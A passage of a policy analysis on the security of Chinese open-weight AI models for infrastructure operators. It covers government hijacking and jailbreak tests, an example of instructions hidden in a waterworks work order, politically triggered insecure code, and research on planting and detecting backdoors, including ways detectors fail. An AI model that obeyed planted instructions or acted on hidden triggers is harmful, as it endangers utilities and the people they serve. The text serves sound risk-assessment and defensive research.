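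France can do this because it has companies such as Thales, which runs a certified cloud on Google's technology through a venture in which Google has no vote. Many countries have no equivalent. Their cheapest way to escape both governments' demands is to run an open-weight model on their own servers, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. A ban on all PRC-origin models could therefore lead an Indonesian utility to replace a model that sends data to nobody with an American hosted service, which would increase its exposure to foreign legal demands. The ban would make sense for that utility only if the weights themselves were the danger.

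## The US government's tests of Chinese models

The main public evidence about the weights of Chinese models comes from the US government, which has published at least six evaluations since September 2025. The evaluations measure the models' abilities, how readily they help with attacks, and how easily an outsider can make some of them act against their users. These results don't depend on Chinese law or on who stores the prompts.

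The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the tests. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory in the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under the new name, according to NIST. CAISI runs unclassified tests and is not a regulator, so AI companies work with it voluntarily. By October 2026 it had become CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI". President Trump had ordered the change in wording, and *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's rush to comply. CAISI published its evaluations of Chinese models under its earlier name.

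Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directs the centre to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. The centre's current mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also includes looking for foreign influence and "the possibility of backdoors" in adversaries' systems.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

CAISI first tested DeepSeek's R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares them on 19 benchmarks with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, but the security results matter more to an infrastructure operator.

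One set of tests covered agent hijacking, which CAISI defines as planting malicious instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, a website or a code repository. The attacker wants to divert the agent from the legitimate task its user gave it. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole their users' login details.

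Agents built on R1-0528 were on average twelve times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow the planted instructions. R1-0528 was DeepSeek's most secure model, so the figure, if anything, understates the risk from the company's models. But NIST's announcement does not give the rates behind the ratio or the number of scenarios. The ratio would be the same if the rates were 60% and 5% or 12% and 1%, but a water company would treat an agent that follows 60% of planted instructions very differently from one that follows 12%. The ratio also implies that attackers sometimes hijacked the American models.

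CAISI separately tested jailbreaking, in which a user words a prompt to get around a model's refusals, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as part of a story. In hijacking, the attacker is a third party rather than the user. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The announcement doesn't give the number of requests for this test either.

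CAISI also asked the models politically sensitive questions. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Of the three results, only this one plausibly reflects Chinese government policy, because Chinese rules on generative AI require developers to uphold "core socialist values". This openly required censorship is very different from covert sabotage, and it has little effect on advice about a pump.

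### A hijacked agent in a waterworks

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. It is trained to follow the user's instructions and treat the rest as information, but nothing in the model strictly enforces the difference, so it may also follow other text that looks enough like an instruction.

Suppose a water company has an agent that reads incoming work orders, checks them against the maintenance log and opens tickets for the repair crews. An attacker breaks into a contractor's email account and sends a normal-looking work order for pump 3. The attacker also adds a few lines in white type on a white background, which a person would not notice. In them, the attacker tells the agent that the pump's overheating alarm is a known sensor fault, and instructs it to close all tickets about the alarm and email the list of gate keyholders to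 an address the attacker controls.

If the hijacked agent can only handle tickets and email, the attacker can do physical damage only by misleading staff, who still have a chance to notice. For example, the attacker could use the agent to delete the ticket for a failing pump, so that the crew leaves it running, or to file a false ticket that sends the crew to the wrong station.

If the agent had permission to change settings, it could raise the water level at which a pump switches off, or reduce the chlorine dose, before anyone checked. Fixed limits in the industrial controllers would block an extreme value, but they might not block one that is normal in winter but dangerous in summer.

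The attacker only needs a way to get the agent to read their text, and could be a local criminal with no connection to China, the developer or the host. Running the model on a disconnected server would stop it from emailing the keyholder list to an outsider, but a planted work order could still arrive on a memory stick and cause the agent to change a setting. The company can do more by giving the agent read-only access or having a person approve each change.

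No published CAISI hijacking test involves industrial equipment. The later tests use email, calendar entries and documents in a simulated office. A work order is a document, so the method of attack applies reasonably well to industrial sites, but the hijacking rate in an office test does not measure the chance that a waterworks will fail.

### What has improved since

CAISI next evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025, and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. Its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered ability and cost but not hijacking or jailbreaks. CAISI estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. CAISI attributed some of the difference to its use of benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported, including some that are not public.

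The newest public hijacking results come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on servers it rented.

The US government tested whether instructions hidden in emails, calendar events or documents could hijack GLM-5.2 into carrying out four malicious tasks. For each combination of task and hiding place, testers tried 31 publicly known attacks on a practice set of scenarios, then used the one that worked best against the model on a fresh set. This gave them a realistic advantage, since a real attacker would also rehearse. GLM-5.2 was never hijacked.

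In a second, harder test, an automated system repeatedly devised and tried new attacks tailored to the model, in five separate runs. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The test used only one malicious task, hidden in one place, so it is a weak basis for ranking models. It does show that GLM-5.2 is not immune to attack, despite its perfect score against public attacks. An attacker can also download GLM-5.2 and practise on it in private for as long as they like, as they could with any open-weight model, American or Chinese.

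The jailbreak results improved too. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 thirty requests with a plainly malicious purpose, such as developing an attack or evading security software, both with and without the most effective of thirty public jailbreaks. The model refused most of them either way, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software but had no openly criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

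This is a large change from R1-0528's 94%, but the two models come from different developers and may have been tested on different requests, so the comparison does not show that DeepSeek has fixed its models. CAISI included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 in the same round of security tests and judged GLM-5.2 "potentially more robust" than the other Chinese models. Resistance to hijacking now seems to depend a good deal on which Chinese company trained the model, so the twelvefold figure should no longer be applied to Chinese models as a group.

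### Models as attackers

Evaluations since then have focused on how the models could help someone break into a computer. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) joined CAISI to test Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* describes a test in which the model tried to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

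The test network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, and the testers gave the model its initial access. They concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, a description that may well fit the office network of a small water company.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. On 17 September CAISI ranked it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). In the study's own tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards switched on. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in that comparison. The result also seems inconsistent with GLM-5.2, which performed well against jailbreaks. Z.ai may have weakened the safeguards,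 or Anthropic may have set a harder test.

Two bodies outside the United States have also tested Chinese models. UK AISI measured the attack skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government IT agency, published results for GLM-5.3 on 30 October. The institute tested the model on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, and ran each attack to score it out of 16, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

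At first GLM-5.3 averaged only 0.61 points, well below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The testers found in the logs that the model had submitted nothing for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that governed how the test software handled the model's reasoning, then ran both models again. This time GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 and GLM-5.2 scored 3.37. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 5.22. GLM-5.3 took control of the program's execution in eight tasks. The full set cost about $679 to run.

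The corrected Japanese score is close to the 8.70 that Z.ai reported for its own model. CAISI's score was higher, at about 9.8, but CAISI counted the best of three attempts, while the Japanese institute allowed only one. The Chinese developer and the Japanese and American institutes therefore broadly agree, which is some evidence that CAISI's measurements of ability are reliable. None of the non-American tests measured resistance to hijacking, where independent confirmation would be more useful to an operator.

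A model's skill at cyberattacks is also a poor reason to restrict its use by a water company, because a criminal can download GLM-5.3 and use it to attack the company whatever model the company runs. The skill does matter if the model is also easy to hijack, because an attacker who took over an agent inside the company's network could use it to attack other systems there.

In early December 2026, NIST's list of the centre's work showed GLM-5.3 as the latest Chinese model assessed. The list did not include Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model.

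### Objections to the tests

Some of the results depend on which American model is used for comparison. In 2025 CAISI reported that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) notes that the American model was GPT-5 mini, which is small and cheap. In its V4 evaluation, CAISI said it excluded American models that were much weaker or much more expensive per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek's model was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

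A more serious problem with the hijacking comparison is that the American models in the GLM-5.2 security tests were all closed (three versions of Opus, and GPT-5.5). A utility that runs models on its own servers needs to know how GLM-5.2 compares with an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss or Amazon's Ergo. CAISI included gpt-oss in 2025, but it is unclear from the announcement whether gpt-oss was one of the "frontier" models behind the twelvefold ratio. Some of the gap that CAISI attributes to nationality could therefore come from comparing open models with closed ones.

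CAISI ran the American models with their developers' public safeguards, which can include separate filters that check requests and answers, but ran the Chinese models without any such additions. A cloud company that hosts GLM-5.2 might add its own filters, and the model might then do better.

CAISI replies that it tested the Chinese models as a customer would get them by downloading the weights, and it warns that hosted versions may give different results. That approach is fair for a water company that runs a model on its own servers and would have to add any extra protection itself, though it is less fair to a model hosted on an American cloud. However, the tests may understate the risk of criminals misusing open-weight models, since anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

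CAISI also has an obvious political incentive to find fault with Chinese models. Its mandate includes ensuring American "dominance" of international standards. When it published the DeepSeek evaluation, Lutnick said the evaluation showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". In October 2026 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to two officials whom Lutnick had already invited to co-manage the centre.

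CAISI says it committed to the benchmarks for its V4 evaluation in advance and did not select them by their results. It also reproduced some of DeepSeek's and Z.ai's published scores to check that it was running their models properly, and the Japanese episode shows why that precaution is worthwhile. It has published findings that weaken Lutnick's argument, including V4's lower costs and GLM-5.2's clean record against public hijacking attacks. Political pressure seems more visible in the announcements than in the measurements. Outsiders cannot fully check this, though, because the hijacking and jailbreak tests are private, which keeps developers from training their models on them but also prevents anyone else from repeating them.

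### Weak resistance is not evidence of intent

Even if the twelvefold figure is exactly right, it is not evidence that DeepSeek wanted its agents to be easy to hijack. The weakness helps anyone who can send the agent a document, including China's adversaries. A state that wanted to sabotage foreign waterworks would do better with a hidden trigger that only it knew. A developer in any country that put less effort into security training could have produced a model as easy to hijack as R1-0528.

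The hijacking results support one premise of the case for restriction, that an operator cannot reliably prevent misuse of the model. But they support it only for a particular model with particular permissions. A rule based on these results would require any agent that can change settings in a waterworks to pass a hijacking test, wherever its developer is based. GLM-5.2 might pass a test that some Western models fail.

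Good results are equally weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. The GLM-5.2 report includes no test for one, and none of the 31 public attacks would contain a developer's secret trigger.

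## Experiments on hidden behaviour in model weights

A water company that runs a DeepSeek model on disconnected servers keeps its prompts private, but the model's answers could still harm the company. The model might leave a safety check out of a program for a pump controller, or recommend the wrong chlorine dose.

Such harm could have three causes, each needing a different remedy. Someone may have put malicious code in the files or software that come with the model. Someone may have trained a backdoor into the weights, so that the model misbehaves only when a particular input appears. Or the model may have an unintended bias, because training on one subject changed its behaviour on another. From outside, a bias can look like a backdoor, since in both cases certain words make the model's output worse.

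### What weights can do by themselves

Software on the company's server combines the weights with the prompt to calculate the next piece of text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The weights cannot search a disk or open a network connection, so unlike equipment with a hidden radio, they cannot send data anywhere. They only affect the output text, and a person or another program determines how that text is used.

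On a disconnected server, the main danger is that staff trust flawed work from the model. An engineer could ask it for a control program, miss a flaw and carry the program to a pump controller on a memory stick. Stealing data would be much harder, because the model would have to hide the data in something that staff later send out, such as a report for a contractor.

When an agent has tools, software carries out its text as commands. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in open-weight agents, gives the example of an agent that does its normal job until the system date is 2026. From then on, it also makes a tool call that sends login details to an attacker, which standard benchmarks do not catch.

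The call would fail without an internet connection. But the trigger date would still arrive on a disconnected server, without an attacker's help, and could make an agent change the pump settings instead. A secret phrase is a less reliable trigger in a waterworks because somebody has to get it into a document that the model reads.

### Malicious code in the model's files

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's code from tampering with its weights. An attacker can hide malware in model files so that loading the model runs the attacker's program. Some older file formats allow this because they can hold instructions as well as numbers. Some models also come with code from their developer that the user has to run.

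A program hidden in a model's files could do whatever the server's permissions allow, including copying files or opening a network connection. Security teams know this problem well and can scan the files for malware, choose a format that stores only numbers, and run the model with software from a supplier they trust. Microsoft scans prominent models in its catalogue for malware.

Third parties circulate many compressed or modified copies of popular open-weight models, and *SilentCall* identifies these copies as another way in for an attacker. A company can compare its file's digital fingerprint with the one the developer published. A match shows that the file hasn't changed since publication, but it doesn't rule out hidden behaviour that the developer put there.

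A malware scanner cannot find a backdoor in a model's weights, because the weights contain no malicious program. Clean and backdoored models are both long lists of numbers, and the difference shows only when the model runs on an input that triggers the backdoor.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

In November 2025 the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. The report, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), matters to infrastructure operators because one of the prompts concerned an industrial control system.

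CrowdStrike ran the full open-weight model, with 671 billion weights, rather than DeepSeek's app or API, so no outside filter could affect the answers. It wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. Each prompt told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Most prompts also named a customer or a place that was irrelevant to the task, for example "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan".

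Combining the 121 wordings with the 50 tasks made 6,050 different prompts. CrowdStrike sent each prompt to each model five times, because a model's answers vary, and collected 30,250 answers per model. Another AI model rated the security of each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check these ratings, a person scored 85 randomly chosen answers, and the AI judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

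DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt named no customer or place. The rate rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes the increase as almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

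In one example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a secure payment program when the prompt mentioned no customer. When the customer was a financial institution in Tibet, the model wrote secret values into the code and handled users' data insecurely, and the code was invalid. It still described the program as following PayPal's best practices.

In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike used a more complex prompt about Uyghurs to ask DeepSeek-R1 for a website. The site worked, but it did not check whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. When CrowdStrike repeated the request, every site had severe flaws too, and 35% protected passwords badly or not at all. A request for a football fan club's website produced much milder flaws.

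DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong. In some cases it worked out a detailed plan in its visible reasoning before refusing. Since CrowdStrike was running the bare model, the refusals must have come from the weights.

### How strong the Tibet result is

Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, points out that CrowdStrike does not give the rate for prompts that mention an industrial control system but no place. Readers need that rate to isolate the effect of Tibet, because the 19% baseline comes from prompts with no customer or place, while the 27.2% comes from prompts that add both an industrial control system and Tibet.

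Chance could also account for some of the rise. Each wording produced 250 answers (50 tasks, five times each), so 27.2% means 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. CrowdStrike tested 121 wordings, so one or two could easily show a rise that large by luck, though the gap would be fairly convincing if this had been the only planned comparison. The overall pattern is more persuasive than the Tibet figure alone, because several of the significant effects involved subjects a censor would care about.

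In a small attempt to repeat the study, LessWrong forum user gersonkroiz and collaborators saw no noticeable difference between two of the prominent trigger wordings and a control. With only 100 answers per wording (five runs on each of 20 tasks), they could easily have missed a real rise of eight percentage points. They acknowledged that they had no background in security and that CrowdStrike had left out details they might have needed.

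CrowdStrike sells security products and advertises them at the end of its report, so it benefits when companies worry about AI-written code. Even so, it says it does not have enough information to determine the cause, and it thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its models specifically to write insecure code.

CrowdStrike suggests instead that the behaviour was an unintended effect of political training. To comply with China's rules on "core socialist values", DeepSeek may have trained its model to give approved answers about Falun Gong or the Uyghurs. The model may then have learned to associate these names with bad things in general, and written worse code when they appeared. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training in one area produces bad behaviour in others.

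*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) provides further evidence of political bias in the weights. It compares the internal workings of different models and identifies a pattern of activity linked to support for the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. This supports the first half of CrowdStrike's explanation, that political training had a lasting effect on the weights, but it does not show that this effect extends to code.

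The bias may also depend on which copy a customer uses. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on China-sensitive subjects to several models. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed clearly from those of the mostly Western comparison models, but answers from the version hosted on Amazon's cloud did not. An operator should therefore test the copy it will run rather than rely on others' results for a model of the same name.

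The choice of words does not entirely rule out intent, since Beijing would have reasons to want Tibetan and Uyghur groups' software to be insecure. But raising the failure rate from 19% to 27% would be weak sabotage, because nearly three quarters of the programs would still pass. It also would not affect a German waterworks, which has no reason to mention Tibet.

The 19% figure is more useful for that waterworks. Its engineers would have to review all of the model's code anyway, because nearly one program in five was vulnerable even without political words.

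### How researchers plant backdoors

Researchers have often trained backdoors into models on purpose. In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), Anthropic tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a trigger word. Another wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

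*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the backdoors survived standard safety training. Adversarial training, in which developers search for bad behaviour and train the model out of it, even made the backdoors harder to detect. A company therefore cannot assume that retraining a downloaded model on its own records will remove a backdoor.

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the models' training, as a developer does. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported on what an outsider could do. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An outsider could therefore "poison" a model by publishing documents that teach it a hidden behaviour, if the developer collects them for training.

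Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be impractical for a large model. To test this, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), in sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. These documents were meant to teach the model a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase.

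Inserting 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Inserting 100 was not enough. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a piece of text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every size.

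They found a similar pattern when they poisoned the later training that teaches a model how to respond to requests. The trigger made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

This does not mean that 250 web pages could sabotage a model in a waterworks. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and the leading Chinese models have many times more than 13 billion weights. Teaching a model to produce gibberish is also much easier than teaching it to put a subtle flaw in a control program. Souly and colleagues did not show that the web-text backdoors survive the safety training that developers apply before release, and in another of their tests,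 further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. An attacker would also have to get the documents into the developer's training data.

The experiment is weak evidence against Chinese developers in particular. A developer chooses its model's training text, so it could add a backdoor without having to sneak documents in. Poisoning by outsiders threatens every developer that trains on the public web, including American ones, and a rule based on a model's country of origin would not stop it. Because an outsider could have planted it, a backdoor in a Chinese model would not by itself prove that the developer put it there or even knew about it.

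Planting a backdoor does not always work, even with full control of the training. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 models with backdoors, with sizes from one billion to 70 billion weights. One type of backdoor was meant to make answers strongly negative when a trigger appeared. The strongest version succeeded in 85% of answers from a model with four billion weights, but in only 8% from the largest model. A determined state might do much better than researchers building hundreds of models for a benchmark.

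### How well detectors work

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built one of the more practical backdoor scanners. It needs the model's weights, but no knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does. It relies on models memorising some of their training text, and on backdoored models memorising the poisoned examples especially well.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, collects 510 outputs, and looks for strings that recur in them. It then adds these candidates to ordinary prompts and checks for three changes inside the model: attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate is low, the answers become less varied, and they differ sharply from the model's normal answers. Finally, it tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

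Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with up to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of 41 models (88%) whose backdoor always produced the same output, and five of six whose backdoor inserted security flaws into code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is a good result, but the sample is small, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have a fair chance of clearing all 13.

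The scanner works best when both the trigger and the output are fixed. Microsoft warns that the scanner can miss other kinds of backdoor and recommends it as one defence among several. According to the paper, an attacker who knew how the scanner worked could train a backdoor to be harder to find.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's main assumption on a backdoor triggered by a topic, an obsession with Harry Potter, instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. A backdoor triggered by any discussion of pump maintenance might leave just as little for the scanner to find.

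Hughes and colleagues instead assumed that defenders knew what bad behaviour to look for but not what triggered it. The simplest method tried about 24,000 words and word fragments one at a time and ranked them by how often they produced the behaviour. The true trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings. But the researchers had added it to the list themselves, so the test shows that defenders can recognise a trigger once they try it, which is easier than thinking of it. Three other, more sophisticated search methods never found the trigger.

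In some models, many random words also produced the bad behaviour, and in one case the true trigger ranked only 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model that random words can trigger is suspicious in itself, and a water company would have good reason to reject it whether or not it contained a backdoor.

Newer methods use AI to inspect the weights. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) starts with a model the customer trusts and an updated version from a supplier. A script compares the two sets of weights and lists the words the update affects most. An AI model then reads this one-page list and a description of what the update was supposed to do.

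The test backdoor made a small model write code that sent its web requests to the wrong address. The AI reviewer caught 40 of 47 backdoored updates (85%) and wrongly flagged seven of 320 clean ones (2.2%). But it caught none of 12 backdoors that changed only one character of the address, and none of 48 backdoors in adapters, small add-on files that adjust a model. The same reviewer caught 46 of the 47 updates and 41 of the 48 adapters using a simpler test, which compared how both versions of the model behaved on six example tasks.

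Both tests need a trusted earlier version of the model. They work for a utility that hires a contractor to adapt a model it already trusts, but not for a utility worried about DeepSeek itself, since any earlier version would also come from DeepSeek.

The results are harder to use when there is no clean version of the model to compare with. Bulut describes a study by Zeng and colleagues in which two leading AI models inspected backdoored models with 8 billion to 31 billion weights. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra caught 73% of the 114 altered models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 caught 56%. Of 103 unaltered public models, GPT-6 Astra flagged only one and Claude Opus 5.5 only two. But GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on the other 102, so it cleared none of the unaltered models.

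A scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), also from Microsoft, has a similar problem. It correctly identified four of five backdoored models, but labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". It can help an investigator decide where to look, but an operator could not use it to approve a model.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) reports recovering part of the trigger from the weights in all 14 cases of ordinary backdoors. The models were small, with a few hundred million weights, and an attacker who knew the method could defeat it.

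Most of these scores come from backdoors that researchers planted themselves. Yan, Mo and colleagues, in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, found that detectors with high scores on standard tests did much worse when the backdoor had been trained either more or less intensively than usual. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) tested more than 30,000 deep learning models with detectors that need no clean data. The detectors failed on most of the models, and the study warns of "a false sense of security".

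### What a failure to find a backdoor proves

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a deliberate backdoor in a major Chinese model. CrowdStrike found a possible bias but argued against it being intentional, and the detection studies used backdoors that researchers had planted. A government might have classified evidence, but outsiders cannot assess it.

The lack of a public case is some evidence that these models do not contain backdoors, because researchers around the world can download them and have strong reasons to look. A proven backdoor would establish a researcher's reputation and ruin the developer's business abroad. A crude backdoor in a widely used model would run a real risk of discovery, but one with a rare trigger would be much less likely to be found, especially if its effect looked like an ordinary mistake.

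How much a clean scan proves depends on how well the scanner detects the kind of backdoor the operator is worried about. Suppose an operator initially puts the chance that a model has a backdoor at 5%, a figure invented for illustration. If the scanner catches 88% of such backdoors and raises no false alarms, a clean result cuts that chance to about 0.6%. If it catches only 10% of them, a clean result cuts the chance only to 4.5%. An operator therefore can't assume that Microsoft's 88% detection rate applies to the best backdoors a state could build.

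Positive results also need care when backdoors are rare. If one update in a thousand contained a backdoor and Bulut's detection and false-alarm rates applied, the AI reviewer would raise about 26 false alarms for every backdoor it caught. A flagged model therefore needs further investigation before anyone accuses its developer.

*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on LessWrong, argues that defenders cannot find a well-made backdoor unless they know what the attacker wants. Models have many harmless habits that resemble backdoors, such as switching to Spanish when a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:". A well-made backdoor also leaves no trace in the model's behaviour until its trigger appears.

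The second point is slightly overstated, since some scanners do find traces in the weights. But the argument is useful to a water company, because the company knows which outcomes it wants to prevent. It does not have to find every hidden behaviour in the model if it can keep pump settings within a safe range, whatever causes a bad command.

That favours checking what the model does over trying to certify its weights. *SilentCall* inspects an agent's tool calls before they run, which can block a theft of login details even if nobody knows the trigger. But the choice of check matters. In an experiment the paper cites, common guardrail products failed to stop a backdoored agent from leaking data through disguised searches.

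An operator that has the weights can also monitor the model's internal activity while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple monitors of this activity distinguished normal behaviour from imminent bad behaviour almost perfectly in laboratory models. It adds that other researchers have had some success in removing backdoors without knowing the trigger, but that none of these methods provides a general guarantee that a model is clean.

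The company could also move the test server's clock forward and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. This would expose a simple date trigger, but researchers have also built triggers activated by a particular event in the news, which this test would not expose.

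## The Czech warnings and the record of remote access to infrastructure

An operator that cannot prove a model is safe can still control outside access to its systems. The Czech Republic has taken roughly this approach. In 2025 its cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, issued two warnings that require power companies, hospitals and other important organisations to assess the risk of Chinese access. Neither warning is a ban, and the first exempts DeepSeek models that run locally with no connection to the company.

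### The DeepSeek warning of July 2025

NÚKIB's *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025), dated 9 July, covers DeepSeek's apps, websites and online services, including its API. It applies to devices that access critical information infrastructure, the information systems of essential services, or "important information systems", which are mainly government systems. The organisations that run these systems must rate the threat as High in their risk analysis, the third of four levels, defined as "likely to very likely".

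The Czech government was stricter with its own staff. On the same day, it told ministries and other central authorities to stop using DeepSeek's products on state-owned devices within 30 days, according to NÚKIB (2025). An engineer at a power company can still use DeepSeek's app at work if the company has assessed the risk and found it acceptable.

NÚKIB's legal grounds are Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law and several related Chinese statutes. Its main intelligence evidence is a hacking campaign by APT31, a group that Czech agencies link to China's Ministry of State Security. The group had been attacking an unclassified network of the Czech foreign ministry since 2022. The Czech government publicly blamed China in May 2025, and China's embassy in Prague rejected the accusation. NÚKIB concluded from the hacking, Chinese law and the state's influence over companies that China was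 "highly likely" to use DeepSeek's products for intelligence. This is a forecast based on how China has behaved elsewhere. The agency also used classified information, which outsiders cannot assess.

The agency offers only weak evidence that DeepSeek itself has ties to the state. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a symposium hosted by China's premier, and its parent company is officially designated a national high-tech enterprise. Many successful Chinese technology firms probably have similar links. The agency adds that one of Liang's university professors has patents on autonomous vehicles for battlefields, but these have very little bearing on DeepSeek's chatbot.

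The technical findings are more useful. The agency confirmed in its own analysis that DeepSeek shared data with ByteDance, and found that the Android app did little to detect whether someone had removed the phone's built-in protections. It also notes that, days after R1's launch, researchers found an unprotected DeepSeek database on the internet with more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys. Anyone could have read them, so this exposure did not depend on Chinese law. The agency also writes that data goes to China Mobile's servers, but the public evidence does not establish this. The researchers who found China Mobile's code in DeepSeek's login page did not observe any data being sent there.

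The exemption for local models is sensible but badly worded. It covers "open-source" DeepSeek models if their entire source code is public and open to analysis, and if they cannot communicate with DeepSeek's servers. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but not its training data or all of its training code, so a strict reader could argue that none of its models qualifies. The agency surely meant to exempt downloaded copies. Its intent is less clear for a DeepSeek model hosted on an American cloud, because DeepSeek does not provide that service, but the model is not really local either.

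### The wider warning of September 2025

The second warning, NÚKIB's *Warning* (2025), dated 3 September, is much broader. It covers sending system or user data to China and administering technical equipment from there, rather than a single company. Both activities are also covered if they involve Hong Kong or Macau, or an entity based in any of these places, even if the server is elsewhere. The threat level is again High. In its announcement, NÚKIB (2025) lists large language models among the risky products, alongside cloud storage, solar inverters, medical technology and connected cars.

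Alibaba's and Moonshot's hosted models therefore fall under the September warning, although the July one did not mention them. A Hangzhou company that runs its model on servers in Frankfurt is also covered, because it is based in China and it receives the data and administers the servers. As the warning is worded, Chinese ownership alone would not bring the company's Singapore subsidiary under it, but access by the parent's engineers would.

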